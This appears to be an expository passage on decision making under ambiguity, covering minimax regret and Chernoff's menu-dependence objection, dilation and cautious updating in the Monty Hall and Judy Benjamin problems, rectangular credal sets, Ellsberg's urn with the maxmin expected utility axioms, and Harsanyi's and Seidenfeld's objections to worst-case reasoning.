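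A more troubling problem is that minimizing worst-case regret does not correct for an allowed set that is much too large. Savage imagined an even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Wrongly accepting and wrongly refusing have the same regret, so under this rule one would toss a coin to decide, although almost anyone would have refused. Savage found the rule most acceptable when the largest regret it allows is small compared with what one could lose by choosing other serious options. The coin forecaster is in this position, risking about 5 bits of regret, compared with 1,000 for always forecasting 1/2.

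### Chernoff's objection

Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that adding an option nobody chooses can change which of the other options has the smallest worst-case regret. For example, suppose the decision maker in the umbrella decision could also cycle to work, which is pleasant on a dry day (a loss of −3) and dangerous in the rain (a loss of 20).

| | Loss in rain | Loss if dry | Largest regret without the bicycle | Largest regret with the bicycle |
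|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Cycle | 20 | −3 | not available | 19 |

Without the bicycle, the decision maker takes the umbrella. When the bicycle is available, the lowest possible loss on a dry day falls from 0 to −3, which raises the regret of carrying an umbrella that day from 2 to 5. The decision maker therefore leaves the umbrella at home, but does not cycle either. If the bicycle then has a flat tyre, the decision maker goes back for the umbrella. Randomizing does not help much, because the probability of taking the umbrella still falls from 2/3 to 1/6 when the bicycle becomes available, even though the probability of cycling is zero.

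This is menu dependence, a violation of the principle that adding or removing an unchosen option should not affect the choice among the rest. Minimizing worst-case loss never violates this principle, because each option's worst case depends on that option alone. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that no fixed ranking of options can represent the choices of someone who minimizes regret.

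Menu dependence also makes manipulation possible. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that, if an option is the cheapest in at least one scenario, someone can make it the minimax regret choice by adding an artificial option with suitable costs. A consultant could use this to steer a client toward a particular project, so a committee has good reason to ask where each option on its list came from.

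Adding an option changes the regrets of the others only if the new option is strictly the best in some state, as cycling is on a dry day. A dominated option is never strictly the best, so adding one leaves those regrets unchanged, as *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes this weaker kind of independence among its axioms for minimax regret.

Manski questions whether the stronger principle matters. Chernoff gave no argument for it beyond a feeling that a reasonable rule should satisfy it. Manski thinks a violation would matter if it harmed the decision maker, but a unique minimax regret choice is never dominated. The economist Amartya Sen argued more generally that one cannot judge a decision rule by such axioms without considering the context. Savage replied that when a group decides, a new option can reasonably change the compromise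 because some members may want it.

These replies show that menu dependence need not lead to a bad choice, but the umbrella example is still almost as odd. The weather is the same with or without the bicycle, and a person who has decided not to cycle has no obvious reason to care how pleasant cycling would have been. This is tolerable if the menu contains every option the decision maker really has, because the benchmark is then the best result that anyone in that position could have achieved.

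Chernoff's objection does not affect the 4.6 bits, because nobody can add a forecast that would change the benchmark. The rules already let the forecaster choose any probability before any toss, and the best forecast for a known bias is the bias itself.

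## Updating a cautious belief in the Monty Hall problem

The coin forecaster chose a rule for all 1,000 tosses before seeing any of them. A cautious person could instead wait for an observation and then guard against the worst case that is still possible. The two approaches give the same forecasts with a single probability distribution, but they can disagree with a set of distributions. The Monty Hall problem is one of the simplest examples of this disagreement.

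A car is behind one of three doors, each with probability 1/3, and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to show a goat and asks whether the contestant wants to switch to the other closed door. Suppose he opens door 3. What is the probability now that the car is behind door 1?

### How the answer depends on the host

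If the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open either of the others, and he opens door 3 with some probability q that the contestant does not know. So the probability that the car is behind door 1 and the host opens door 3 is q/3, while the probability that it is behind door 2 and he opens door 3 is 1/3. Once he has opened door 3, the probability of door 1 is

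(q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = q/(1 + q).

| Host's habit when he has a choice | How often door 3 opens | Probability of door 1 after door 3 opens | Probability of door 1 after door 2 opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens door 2 (q = 0) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Tosses a coin (q = 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always opens door 3 (q = 1) | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

Before the host opens a door, the probability that the prize is behind door 1 is exactly 1/3. Afterwards it could be anything from 0 to 1/2, whichever door the host opens. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, call it dilation when the bounds on an event's probability widen after every possible observation.

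Each step in the calculation that produces dilation is correct, and an example from the statistician Peter Walley shows why the result can be reasonable even though it looks like a mistake. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is 1/2. After the first toss lands heads, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because the first result is relevant but nobody knows in which direction. The second toss might always match the first or always differ from it.

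The wider range becomes a problem when a decision depends on it. A Bayesian theorem due to Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good implies that free information is always worth having before a decision. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with this theorem.

Many people ignore the host's habit and answer 1/2, since two doors remain and they were equally likely at first. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, call this naive conditioning, because it treats "the host opened door 3" as if it meant only "the car is not behind door 3". That is valid only if the host was equally likely to open door 3 whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2, a condition statisticians call "coarsening at random". The host always opens door 3 when the car is behind door 2, so he must also always open it when the car is behind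 door 1 (q = 1). But then he opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so 1/2 cannot be the right answer both when he opens door 2 and when he opens door 3.

Even a contestant who keeps the whole range knows that switching can't reduce the chance of winning, because door 1 never has more than an even chance of hiding the car. But *Updating with incomplete observations* (2014) finds no strict preference for switching, because one possible host makes the two doors equally likely. If the host may also decline to open a door, the range becomes 0 to 1. For example, if he opens one only when the contestant has picked the car, door 1 is certain to hide it.

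### One problem, two games

Suppose the contestant has to state a probability for each closed door and suffers the log loss in bits. A plan specifies the forecast for each door the host might open. Consider the plan of giving door 1 a probability of 1/3 and the other closed door 2/3, whichever door he opens. The loss is 1.585 bits if the car is behind door 1 and 0.585 bits if it is not. The car is behind door 1 a third of the time, so the expected loss is

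1/3 × 1.585 + 2/3 × 0.585 = 0.918 bits.

The host's habit does not appear in this calculation, so the plan is an equalizer. If the host tosses a coin, 1/3 and 2/3 are also the correct probabilities after either door opens, and any other forecast does worse on average. The plan and the coin-tossing host therefore form a saddle point, and no other plan can guarantee 0.918 bits. The plan gives the usual textbook answer to the Monty Hall problem without the usual assumption that the host tosses a coin.

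Now suppose the contestant makes no plan. After door 3 opens, the contestant works out that door 1 hides the prize with a probability between 0 and 1/2, then plays a new game in which nature can choose any probability in this range. Nature picks the distribution with the highest entropy, which is 1/2 for each remaining door. The cautious forecast is the same distribution, and its loss is exactly 1 bit.

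| Forecast for door 1 and the other closed door | Worst expected loss, judged beforehand | Worst expected loss, judged after a door opens |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.918 | 1.085 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Each forecast is best by one of the two standards. The contestant's choices therefore lack dynamic consistency, the property that a plan judged best before an observation is still judged best after it. The contestant can foresee the change of mind because it happens whichever door opens.

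Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain the disagreement with two games against a bookmaker, who plays the part of nature. The bookmaker chooses a distribution from the allowed set before the observation in the first game and after it in the second. Minimizing the worst case beforehand is the right strategy for the first game, and minimizing it again after the observation is right for the second. The contestant seems inconsistent only because the game has changed. In the second game, an observation can leave the decision maker worse off because the bookmaker can use it too.

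For the Monty Hall problem, the second game is hard to take seriously because no single host could behave as it assumes. Whether door 2 or door 3 is opened, nature chooses a host who always prefers that door. Under any actual host, always announcing 1/2 and 1/2 has an expected loss of 1 bit, compared with 0.918 bits for the plan, so in Wald's terms the plan dominates the fresh forecast.

The same thing can happen when the contestant only has to choose a door. Count a missed car as a loss of 1 and add a fee of 0.02 for switching. Always switching has an expected loss of 1/3 + 0.02, or about 0.35, with any host. Someone who waits until a door has opened, and then protects against the worst case, switches only half the time and has an expected loss of 0.51. (Grünwald and Halpern charge their fee slightly differently and get a probability of switching just under 1/2.)

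### When to ignore an observation

The best plan keeps the probability of door 1 at 1/3, so it doesn't use the information about which door the host opened. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern study when this is the right response to evidence. In their example, a doctor deciding whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some districts, but the doctor has no idea which.

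Suppose that 10% of such patients have tuberculosis and that both mistakes are equally bad. A doctor who ignores the address diagnoses flu every time and is wrong in 10% of cases, however address and disease are related. A doctor who updates on the address can no longer rule out any probability of tuberculosis between 0 and 1, so the choice that minimizes the worst-case error rate is to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time. This result also requires that the doctor not know what share of patients comes from each district. If half came from each of two districts, the probability of tuberculosis could not exceed 20% in either, and the doctor would still diagnose flu.

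Ignoring an observation gives the best worst-case guarantee if two conditions hold. First, for every allowed distribution of the quantity that matters, such as the disease, the allowed set must include a case in which the quantity has that distribution and is independent of the observation. Second, the loss must not depend directly on the observation. Nature can then make the observation worthless, so no plan that uses it has a better guarantee than one that ignores it.

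Whether this condition holds can depend on how one describes the problem. If the outcomes are the three doors, the host's action is never independent of the car's position, because he never reveals the car. Grünwald and Halpern show that, with the small fee, a contestant who uses this description gets the wrong answer both by conditioning and by ignoring the host. A contestant who ignores the host still gives every door probability 1/3, and so has no reason to pay to switch. But if the outcomes are only whether the first choice was right or wrong, and the host tosses a coin when he could open either door, then the door he opens is independent of the outcome, and a contestant who ignores which door it was will switch.

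Calibration is also a reason not to update the whole set. Over many shows, someone who did so would always give the probability of door 1 as "between 0 and 1/2", and the car would be there in a third of those shows. Answering "1/3" would be calibrated and more informative.

Teddy Seidenfeld noticed that a decision maker who chooses afresh after each observation would accept a penalty to avoid learning something. The contestant who expects to forecast 1/2 and 1/2 would accept a penalty of up to 0.082 bits to avoid finding out which door the host opened. The doctor would accept a larger one to avoid hearing the address. Seidenfeld counts this against choosing afresh, and regards the disagreement between the two methods as a problem for worst-case reasoning generally. Thomas Augustin sees sound arguments on both sides. Grünwald and Halpern prefer either planning ahead or ignoring the observation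 to choosing afresh.

Their case for ignoring information is limited, though. In one of their examples there are two districts, the diseases are equally common, and one misdiagnosis causes 1.4 times the loss of the other. A Bayesian doctor starts from a uniform prior over the possible links between district and disease and has seen four earlier patients. If the district is irrelevant, the Bayesian's expected loss is about 14% higher than that of a doctor who ignores the district. If the district completely determines the disease, the Bayesian diagnoses every patient correctly, while the doctor who ignores it is wrong half the time. Someone who cares about regret would therefore much prefer to be the Bayesian.

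### Cautious updating on other partial reports

van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Probability Updating*, extend the first game to any report that narrows down the possibilities. For example, someone throws a fair die and announces either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6". A throw of 3 or 4 fits both announcements, and nobody knows how the announcer chooses between them.

After the announcement "1 to 4", naive conditioning and a new worst-case game played at that point both give each of the four faces probability 1/4. The best plan under log loss instead gives 1 and 2 probability 1/3 each, and 3 and 4 probability 1/6 each. Its expected loss is 1.918 bits for every possible announcer, compared with 2 bits for the even forecast.

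The plan follows a rule that van Ommen and colleagues call reverse coarsening at random. An outcome should have the same probability after every report that nature uses and that doesn't rule it out. In the die game, the probability of a 3 is 1/6 after either announcement. In the Monty Hall problem, the probability that the prize is behind door 1 is 1/3 whichever door the host opens. Under log loss, the penalty for a given outcome is then the same for every such report, so nature gains nothing by changing how it selects reports.

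A cautious belief does not always change with the loss function. If every report leaves two possible outcomes, as in the Monty Hall problem, the same updating rule is optimal for many losses that treat the outcomes alike, including the Brier score. It is also optimal for a gambler who reinvests all winnings over many rounds. This gambler should put a third of the money on door 1 and two-thirds on the other closed door, whatever odds the bookmaker offers. Van Ommen and colleagues therefore suggest that these probabilities can express what a cautious person should believe, as well as guide a particular decision.

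A small change to the game removes this agreement. Suppose two small doors replace door 3, each with a 1/6 chance of hiding the car, and the host opens either door 2 or both small doors. Under log loss, door 1 still has probability 1/3 in both cases. Under the Brier score, the cautious probability of door 1 is 0.38 if door 2 stays closed and 0.28 if the two small doors stay closed. As with the football match, it is hard to call either answer the correct belief.

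### Judy Benjamin and maximum entropy

The Monty Hall problem also helps explain an older conflict between maximum entropy and conditioning. In *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, Van Fraassen (1981) introduced a soldier, Judy Benjamin, who is lost in a region with four equal areas. Blue territory and Red territory each contain two of them, a Headquarters area and a Second Company area. She gives each area a probability of 1/4. Before her radio fails, an officer tells her that, if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its Headquarters area.

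Maximum entropy raises the probability of Blue from 1/2 to 0.533, although most people expect it to stay the same because the message seems unrelated to whether she is in Blue or Red territory. If she is in Blue territory, the two areas are still equally likely, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about her position, whereas the 3 to 1 odds in Red territory leave only 0.811 bits. The distribution with the highest overall entropy therefore moves some probability from Red to Blue.

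The main problem is the direction of the change, not its size. Any odds except 1 to 1 reduce the uncertainty within Red territory, whether they favour Headquarters or Second Company, so maximum entropy can raise the probability of Blue but never lower it. Judy could work this out before turning on the radio. But a Bayesian's present probability is the average of the probabilities she expects to have after the possible messages. Judy's present probability of 1/2 for Blue must therefore be too low, unless she is certain that she will hear odds of 1 to 1.

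Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony made an early version of this argument in 1971. Seidenfeld strengthened it in 1986 by showing that, even if the problem includes the officer's possible messages, no prior over messages and positions makes conditioning agree with maximum entropy here. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern prove that the conflict also arises in much simpler cases, and that the two methods agree essentially only in trivial ones.

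Bovens (2010), in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty*, considers the limiting case in which the officer is certain that if Judy is in Red territory, she is in its Headquarters area. This message rules out one of four equally likely areas, so naive conditioning gives Blue a probability of 2/3, and maximum entropy agrees. This answer has the same weakness as the answer 1/2 in the Monty Hall problem. Suppose the officer always sends a message of this form, naming one of the two Red areas. If Judy is in Blue territory, he can truthfully name either. If he then chooses by tossing a coin, the probability of Blue stays at 1/2. If we don't know how he chooses, the probability of Blue could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

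The usual maximum entropy update is thus a new game played after the message arrives. The message fixes the allowed set, and how the officer chose the message has no effect. A forecaster can avoid this, as the contestant's plan does, by first including the possible messages in the problem and then maximizing the conditional entropy. But Judy had no reason to list every sentence an officer might say over the radio.

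*The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) disputes that the example refutes maximum entropy, and argues that a more careful intuitive treatment supports the maximum entropy answer. In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, Douven and Romeijn (2009) use a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which assigns new probabilities to some groups of outcomes and keeps the relative probabilities within each group. Keeping Blue at 1/2 and dividing Red into 3/8 and 1/8 fits this rule, but the rule does not require Blue to stay at 1/2. To keep it there, Judy needs a further reason to believe that the message has nothing to do with which territory she is in.

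### Sticking to the plan

The simplest remedy is to choose a plan beforehand and follow it. This keeps the 0.918-bit guarantee, and the contestant will never pay to avoid information. Following the plan is also equivalent to ordinary conditioning with a single distribution, the least favourable one, in which the host tosses a coin when he can open either door.

The contestant must be willing to follow the plan after the door has opened, when another forecast has a better worst case. Someone who then knows only that door 1 has a probability between 0 and 1/2 may see little reason to accept a possible expected loss of 1.085 bits instead of 1. But the higher loss after one door opens comes with a lower loss after the other. If the host opens door 3 whenever he can, the plan's expected loss is 1.085 bits after he opens door 3 but only 0.585 bits after he opens door 2, which happens in a third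 of shows.

This answer makes the forecast after one door opens depend on the stakes had the other door opened. Suppose the show scores the forecast only if the host opens door 3, so the contestant loses nothing if he opens door 2. Nature's best choice is now a host who opens door 3 whenever possible, because the forecast is then scored more often. The best forecast after door 3 opens changes from 1/3 for door 1 and 2/3 for door 2 to 1/2 for each, even though the contestant has seen the same door open and knows the same things about the host.

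That is acceptable for a policy, but odd for a belief about where the car is. It also requires the decision maker to keep track of the losses in the other cases, as the infra-Bayesian update does. Planning is possible only if the decision maker can list the possible observations in advance, which was already unrealistic for Judy.

### Allowed sets that permit backward reasoning

Economists often study decisions by people who cannot commit to future actions. They usually solve these problems backwards, finding the best choice after each observation and using the results to work out the earlier choices. Epstein and Schneider (2003) found a condition, called rectangularity, under which this works for people who judge each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of distributions.

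An allowed set is rectangular if nature can separately choose the probabilities of the observations and the conditional probabilities given each observation, and every combination of these choices is in the set. With two observations, for example, nature can take the distribution given the first from one member of the set and the distribution given the second from another.

Any plan has a worst expected loss after each observation. The average of these losses, weighted by the allowed probabilities of the observations that make it largest, is never lower than the plan's worst expected loss judged beforehand, because nature can choose a different distribution after each observation. For the forecast of 1/3 and 2/3, the average is 1.085 and the worst expected loss beforehand is 0.918. In a rectangular set the two are equal, since a single allowed distribution combines all the separate worst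 cases. Choosing the best action after each observation then gives a plan that was also best beforehand. Grünwald and Halpern prove this for every loss function in problems with finitely many outcomes and actions. They add that every plan that is best beforehand remains best afterwards if each allowed distribution gives every observation a positive probability.

The allowed set in the Monty Hall problem is not rectangular. It includes a host who gives door 1 a probability of 1/2 when he opens door 3, and another who does so when he opens door 2, but no host who does both. With such a host, the overall probability of door 1 would be 1/2, but the contestant knows it is 1/3.

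One can always enlarge a set until it is rectangular. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) describes this as adding experts to a panel until it has the smallest rectangular set of opinions that includes the original ones. On the Monty Hall panel, the new experts would include some who think the first choice is right half the time. The plan and the later choice are then both 1/2 and 1/2, with a loss of 1 bit. The contestant is now consistent, but only by ignoring that the car was equally likely to be behind each door.

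The doctor would lose even more information by becoming consistent. The smallest rectangular set contains every possible relationship between address and disease, combined with every possible overall rate of tuberculosis, so the doctor would have to forget that only 10% of patients have it.

Rectangularity is natural when the evidence about each stage is separate. Suppose a forecaster knows that the chance of rain today is between 0.3 and 0.5, and that the chance tomorrow is between 0.6 and 0.8 after a wet day and between 0.1 and 0.3 after a dry one. If nothing else connects these numbers, every combination is possible and the set of probability distributions is rectangular. But if the forecaster also learns that tomorrow's overall chance of rain is exactly 0.4, some combinations become impossible and the set is no longer rectangular. Knowing an overall probability usually has this effect,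 so rectangularity is likely to fail in exactly the problems where that knowledge keeps the worst case reasonable.

A set is rectangular only for a particular order of observations. Someone who might learn tomorrow's weather before today's could need a different set, even though the weather is the same.

Backward reasoning also restricts people who are cautious but don't consider only the worst case. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that, under a standard assumption about preferring better outcomes over time, backward reasoning requires constant absolute ambiguity aversion. This means that adding the same sure amount of utility to every outcome cannot make a person more or less wary of unknown probabilities, which excludes anyone who becomes less cautious as they become better off. The worst-case rule meets the requirement because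 a sure gain raises every expected utility equally.

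## Ellsberg's urn and the arguments for and against assuming the worst

In the games so far, the decision maker adopted the rule of guarding against the worst allowed distribution. Economists reached the same rule by looking for a theory that would explain choices people actually make. The best-known of these choices come from a 1961 thought experiment.

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and a winning bet pays $100. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg asked people to choose between betting on red and betting on black, and then between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow".

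| Bet | Lowest chance of winning | Highest chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The most common answers were red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. No single set of probabilities fits both answers. Someone who maximizes expected utility and prefers red to black must think red more probable than black. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies the opposite, because yellow adds the same probability to both bets. The size of the prize and the person's attitude to risk make no difference, since every bet ends in either $100 or nothing.

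Both answers are consistent with choosing the bet whose lowest chance of winning is higher, since 1/3 is more than 0 and 2/3 is more than 1/3. A credal set is a closed convex set of distributions that represents a belief. Maxmin expected utility is the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected utility over a credal set is highest. When utility is the negative of loss, that option is the robust Bayes act.

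The rule explains the answers only if the number of red balls is known. If nature could fill the whole urn as it liked, all four bets would have a lowest chance of zero, and a cautious person would be indifferent between them. Minimizing worst-case regret doesn't explain the answers either, because in each pair either bet's chance of winning could be as much as 1/3 lower than the other's.

Many people kept their answers after seeing the conflict with expected utility. According to Ellsberg, they included Savage, whose own axioms rule out this pattern.

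### How many people avoid the unknown chances

Oechssler and Roomets (2014), in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, surveyed 40 experiments with urns of this kind. The share of subjects who were ambiguity averse, or avoided the unknown chances, ranged from 8% to 93%, with a mean of 57%. Some of them may have thought the bets equally good and picked the known chance to break the tie. In the studies that checked for a strict preference, the average share was 51%.

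Subjects may also suspect that the experimenter has filled the urn to make them lose, in which case they really do face an opponent. To rule this out, Oechssler and Roomets had subjects hammer nails into a board without knowing what it was for. The board became the back of a machine in which rubber balls bounced off the nails, and the bins where the balls landed determined the mix of the two unknown colours. Nobody could know that mix in advance. About 40% of subjects still avoided the unknown colours, and about 25% sought them out. The proportions were similar in a control test in which the experimenters could have chosen the mix.

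Other experiments have found less ambiguity aversion. In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference*, Chen removed the possibility that someone else knew the unknown chances, and subjects then preferred the ambiguous bet. In *What I Disbelieve* (2026), subjects could express neutrality by ranking how strongly they disbelieved each possibility, and neutrality was the most common response. Ambiguity aversion is common but depends on the set-up, and how often people show it is not evidence that it is rational.

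### The axioms behind maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out exactly which preferences the rule describes. (The journal version appeared in 1989.) They consider acts, each of which assigns a lottery with known odds to every possible state, such as the colour of the ball. A mixture of two acts gives, in each state, a lottery between what the two acts would give there. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state. Their theorem uses six axioms:

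| Axiom | Requirement | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | The person can rank any two acts, and the rankings are transitive | One scale for all acts |
| Continuity | If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse | A number for each act, equal to the utility of a constant act that is just as good |
| Monotonicity | An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall | No negative probabilities |
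| Certainty independence | Mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking | Expected utility for known odds, and one credal set for large and small stakes |
| Uncertainty aversion | If two acts are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either | The minimum over the set |
| Non-degeneracy | The person strictly prefers some act to another | A unique credal set |

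The independence axiom in the usual theory of expected utility is stronger. It says that mixing two acts with any third act leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose a person likes the bets on black and yellow equally and tosses a fair coin to choose between them. The chance of winning is then 1/3 whatever the urn contains, because any shortage of black balls is matched by an equal surplus of yellow ones. Under the stronger axiom, the coin toss is no better than betting on yellow. Uncertainty aversion allows it to be better, and for someone who considers every possible mix of black and yellow balls, the coin toss raises the lowest chance of winning from 0 to 1/3.

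The proof uses the same geometry as Wald's complete class theorem:

1. Weak order, continuity and certainty independence give each act a value. Adding a constant to the utilities in all states adds that constant to the value, and doubling the utilities doubles it.
2. Uncertainty aversion then makes the value a concave function of the utilities. The value of a mixture is at least the average of the separate values.
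3. A concave function has a flat surface that touches it at any chosen act and lies on or above it everywhere else. Such a surface is a weighted sum of the utilities in the different states.
4. Monotonicity ensures that no weight is negative, and certainty independence ensures that the weights add up to 1. They are therefore a probability distribution.
5. The credal set consists of all these distributions and their mixtures and limits. The value of an act is its lowest expected utility over the set.

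If mixing equally good acts made no difference, the function would be flat and one distribution would be enough, as in ordinary expected utility. If mixing never helped but could hurt, the person would judge each act by its highest expected utility instead.

### A credal set inferred from choices

The theorem starts from a person's preferences and constructs a set of distributions that reproduces those preferences. Because the construction does not use evidence, the set may differ from Γ, the set of distributions that the evidence allows.

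Ellsberg proposed a rule that shows the difference. The decision maker forms a best estimate of the probabilities and has a degree of confidence in it, say 1/4. The value of a bet is 1/4 of its expected utility under the estimate plus 3/4 of its lowest expected utility over the reasonable distributions. If the estimate gives each colour 1/3, and winning has a utility of 1, the bet on black is worth 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 0 = 1/12, and the bet on "red or yellow" is worth 5/12. The bets on red and on "black or yellow" are worth 1/3 and 2/3 as before, so the rule produces the usual answers.

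These are also the values for someone who uses maxmin expected utility with a credal set in which the probability of black runs from 1/12 to 7/12. The evidence allows a wider range, from 0 to 2/3, because the urn could contain anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls. If confidence in the estimate rises to 3/4, the credal set narrows to probabilities between 1/4 and 5/12. Two people who know the same things about the urn can therefore have different credal sets, because one trusts the estimate more or is less averse to ambiguity.

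Ellsberg based this rule on Hodges and Lehmann's compromise between a guessed prior and the worst case, and described it as conservatism rather than pessimism. The decision maker acts as if the worst were somewhat more likely than it is under their best estimate, but does not expect it to happen.

An experimenter can measure one end of the credal set by varying the chance of red until the subject is indifferent between red and black. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012) looked for such points of indifference in *How much ambiguity aversion*. The experimenter cannot tell from this measurement whether a narrow set reflects strong evidence or a mild dislike of ambiguity.

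Gilboa and Schmeidler note that their axioms imply Wald's minimax rule if we interpret the credal set as the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem. The axioms do not justify that interpretation. Someone could satisfy all six axioms with a set that contains only false distributions, and the worst-case guarantee would then not cover the true one.

### The case against Ellsberg's choices

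Savage's objection rests on the sure-thing principle, according to which a choice between two acts should not depend on what happens in states where they have the same result. If the ball is yellow, both bets in the first pair lose and both bets in the second pair win, so yellow gives no reason to choose one bet over the other in either pair. If the ball is red or black, the two pairs offer the same choice. Someone who picks red in the first pair should therefore pick "red or yellow" in the second. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of decision "finds such ready acceptance".

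A cautious person can answer that yellow matters because its unknown share offsets the unknown share of black. Adding yellow to a bet on black turns an unknown chance of winning into a known one, and adding it to a bet on red turns a known chance into an unknown one. The critic's best reply is that only one ball is drawn and it can't be both black and yellow, so it is hard to see how the result in one case can make up for the result in the other.

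*On rereading Savage* (2021) describes a case where ambiguity aversion looks plainly irrational. It interprets the sure-thing principle as presuming that one person holds both preferred bets on a single draw. Someone who holds both "red" and "black or yellow" receives $100 whatever happens, and so does someone who holds both "black" and "red or yellow". An ambiguity-averse person who pays a dollar to swap "black" for "red", and another to swap "red or yellow" for "black or yellow", has therefore spent two dollars to exchange a certain $100 for a certain $100.

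Someone who applies maxmin expected utility to both choices at once has no reason to do this, because the two packages have the same worst case. The mistake happens only when the person evaluates each choice separately. But people rarely know which later choices will be relevant to a present one, and a Bayesian can avoid paying for nothing without knowing this.

The statistician Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that someone free to bet on either black or yellow can toss a coin to decide, which gives a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the mix. This person has no reason to pay for a bet on red.

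Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, built an experiment around this kind of hedge. One urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and another held 100 green or yellow balls in an unknown proportion. Subjects could bet on white, green or yellow. Before seeing two draws with replacement from the unknown urn, they had to say how they would bet after each possible result.

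Whatever the proportion, "green then yellow" is as likely as "yellow then green". Betting on green after one of these results and on yellow after the other therefore wins half the time. Betting on white after both wins only 49% of the time. Yet 17 of the 27 subjects bet on white after both, and one more chose a different dominated plan. Of the 17, 15 said they would also have bet on white if there had been no draws.

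Someone following maxmin expected utility, or most of its rivals, would never choose a plan that another plan beats for every mix of balls in the urn. The sample is small, but it suggests that many people who make the usual choices are not following any of these theories. This weakens maxmin expected utility as a description of behaviour but not as advice, since someone who followed it would have taken the hedge.

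### Harsanyi's job offer

The economist John Harsanyi argued against using worst-case reasoning to make decisions. He was responding to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people choosing their society's institutions without knowing their own place in it would judge each arrangement by its worst-off member. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, describes a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst result of staying is a poor job, while the worst result of flying is death in a crash, so the maximin rule requires staying, however small the chance of a crash. Harsanyi adds that someone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street or get married.

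Suppose the New York job has a utility of 1, the Chicago job 10 and death −1,000,000. If the chance of a crash is p, flying has an expected utility of 10(1 − p) − 1,000,000p. This is above 1 when p is below about nine in a million.

| Allowed chance of a crash | Lowest expected utility of staying | Lowest expected utility of flying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | −1,000,000 | Stay |
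| At most one in 100,000 | 1 | −0.0001 | Stay |
| At most one in a million | 1 | 8.99999 | Fly |

With no limit on p, nature makes the crash certain and Harsanyi is clearly right. If p can be at most one in a million, the choice reverses, even though death remains possible. The rule Harsanyi criticises judges each option by its worst outcome, which is the same as letting nature choose any distribution. He objects that behaviour should not depend wholly on an unlikely event "regardless of how little probability" one gives it. Under maxmin expected utility, behaviour does depend on that probability, because the choice is based on the highest value the evidence allows.

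The middle row shows the part of the objection that still holds. Suppose safety records suggest one crash in a million flights but can't rule out one in 100,000. The cautious New Yorker stays at home. A Bayesian who thinks the two rates equally likely expects a utility of about 4.5 from flying and takes the job, which seems much more sensible. The upper limit on the crash rate determines the cautious choice, and for rare events that limit is usually the hardest number to estimate.

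Harsanyi accepts that worst-case reasoning sometimes gives reasonable advice, but only where it does almost as well as maximizing expected utility. The last row is such a case, since a Bayesian who was sure that the chance was no higher than one in a million would also fly. Limiting the chance answers the objection that the cautious rule is absurd, but the example gives no reason to prefer that rule to an ordinary estimate.

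### Paying to avoid free information

An urn can also illustrate Teddy Seidenfeld's objection that a person who assumes the worst may pay to remain ignorant. Without the red balls, the chance of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 1. A ticket pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and the drawn ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. The chance of winning is 1/2 for every mix of colours, so the ticket is worth $50 to someone whose utility is proportional to money.

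Suppose a dealer offers $40 for the ticket. The owner refuses while the coin is covered. If the owner sees the coin before answering and it shows heads, the ticket wins only if the ball is black, and the lowest chance of that is zero, so the owner sells. The same happens after tails. This effect is called dilation, and it also occurs in the Monty Hall problem. An owner who foresees it would pay up to $10 to keep the coin covered, even though looking is free and the owner doesn't have to sell.

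Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad*, show that Good's theorem about the value of free evidence does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for them. They think the likely point of dispute is how to treat sequences of choices. As in the Monty Hall problem, someone who can keep to a plan made beforehand has no reason to avoid looking at the evidence.

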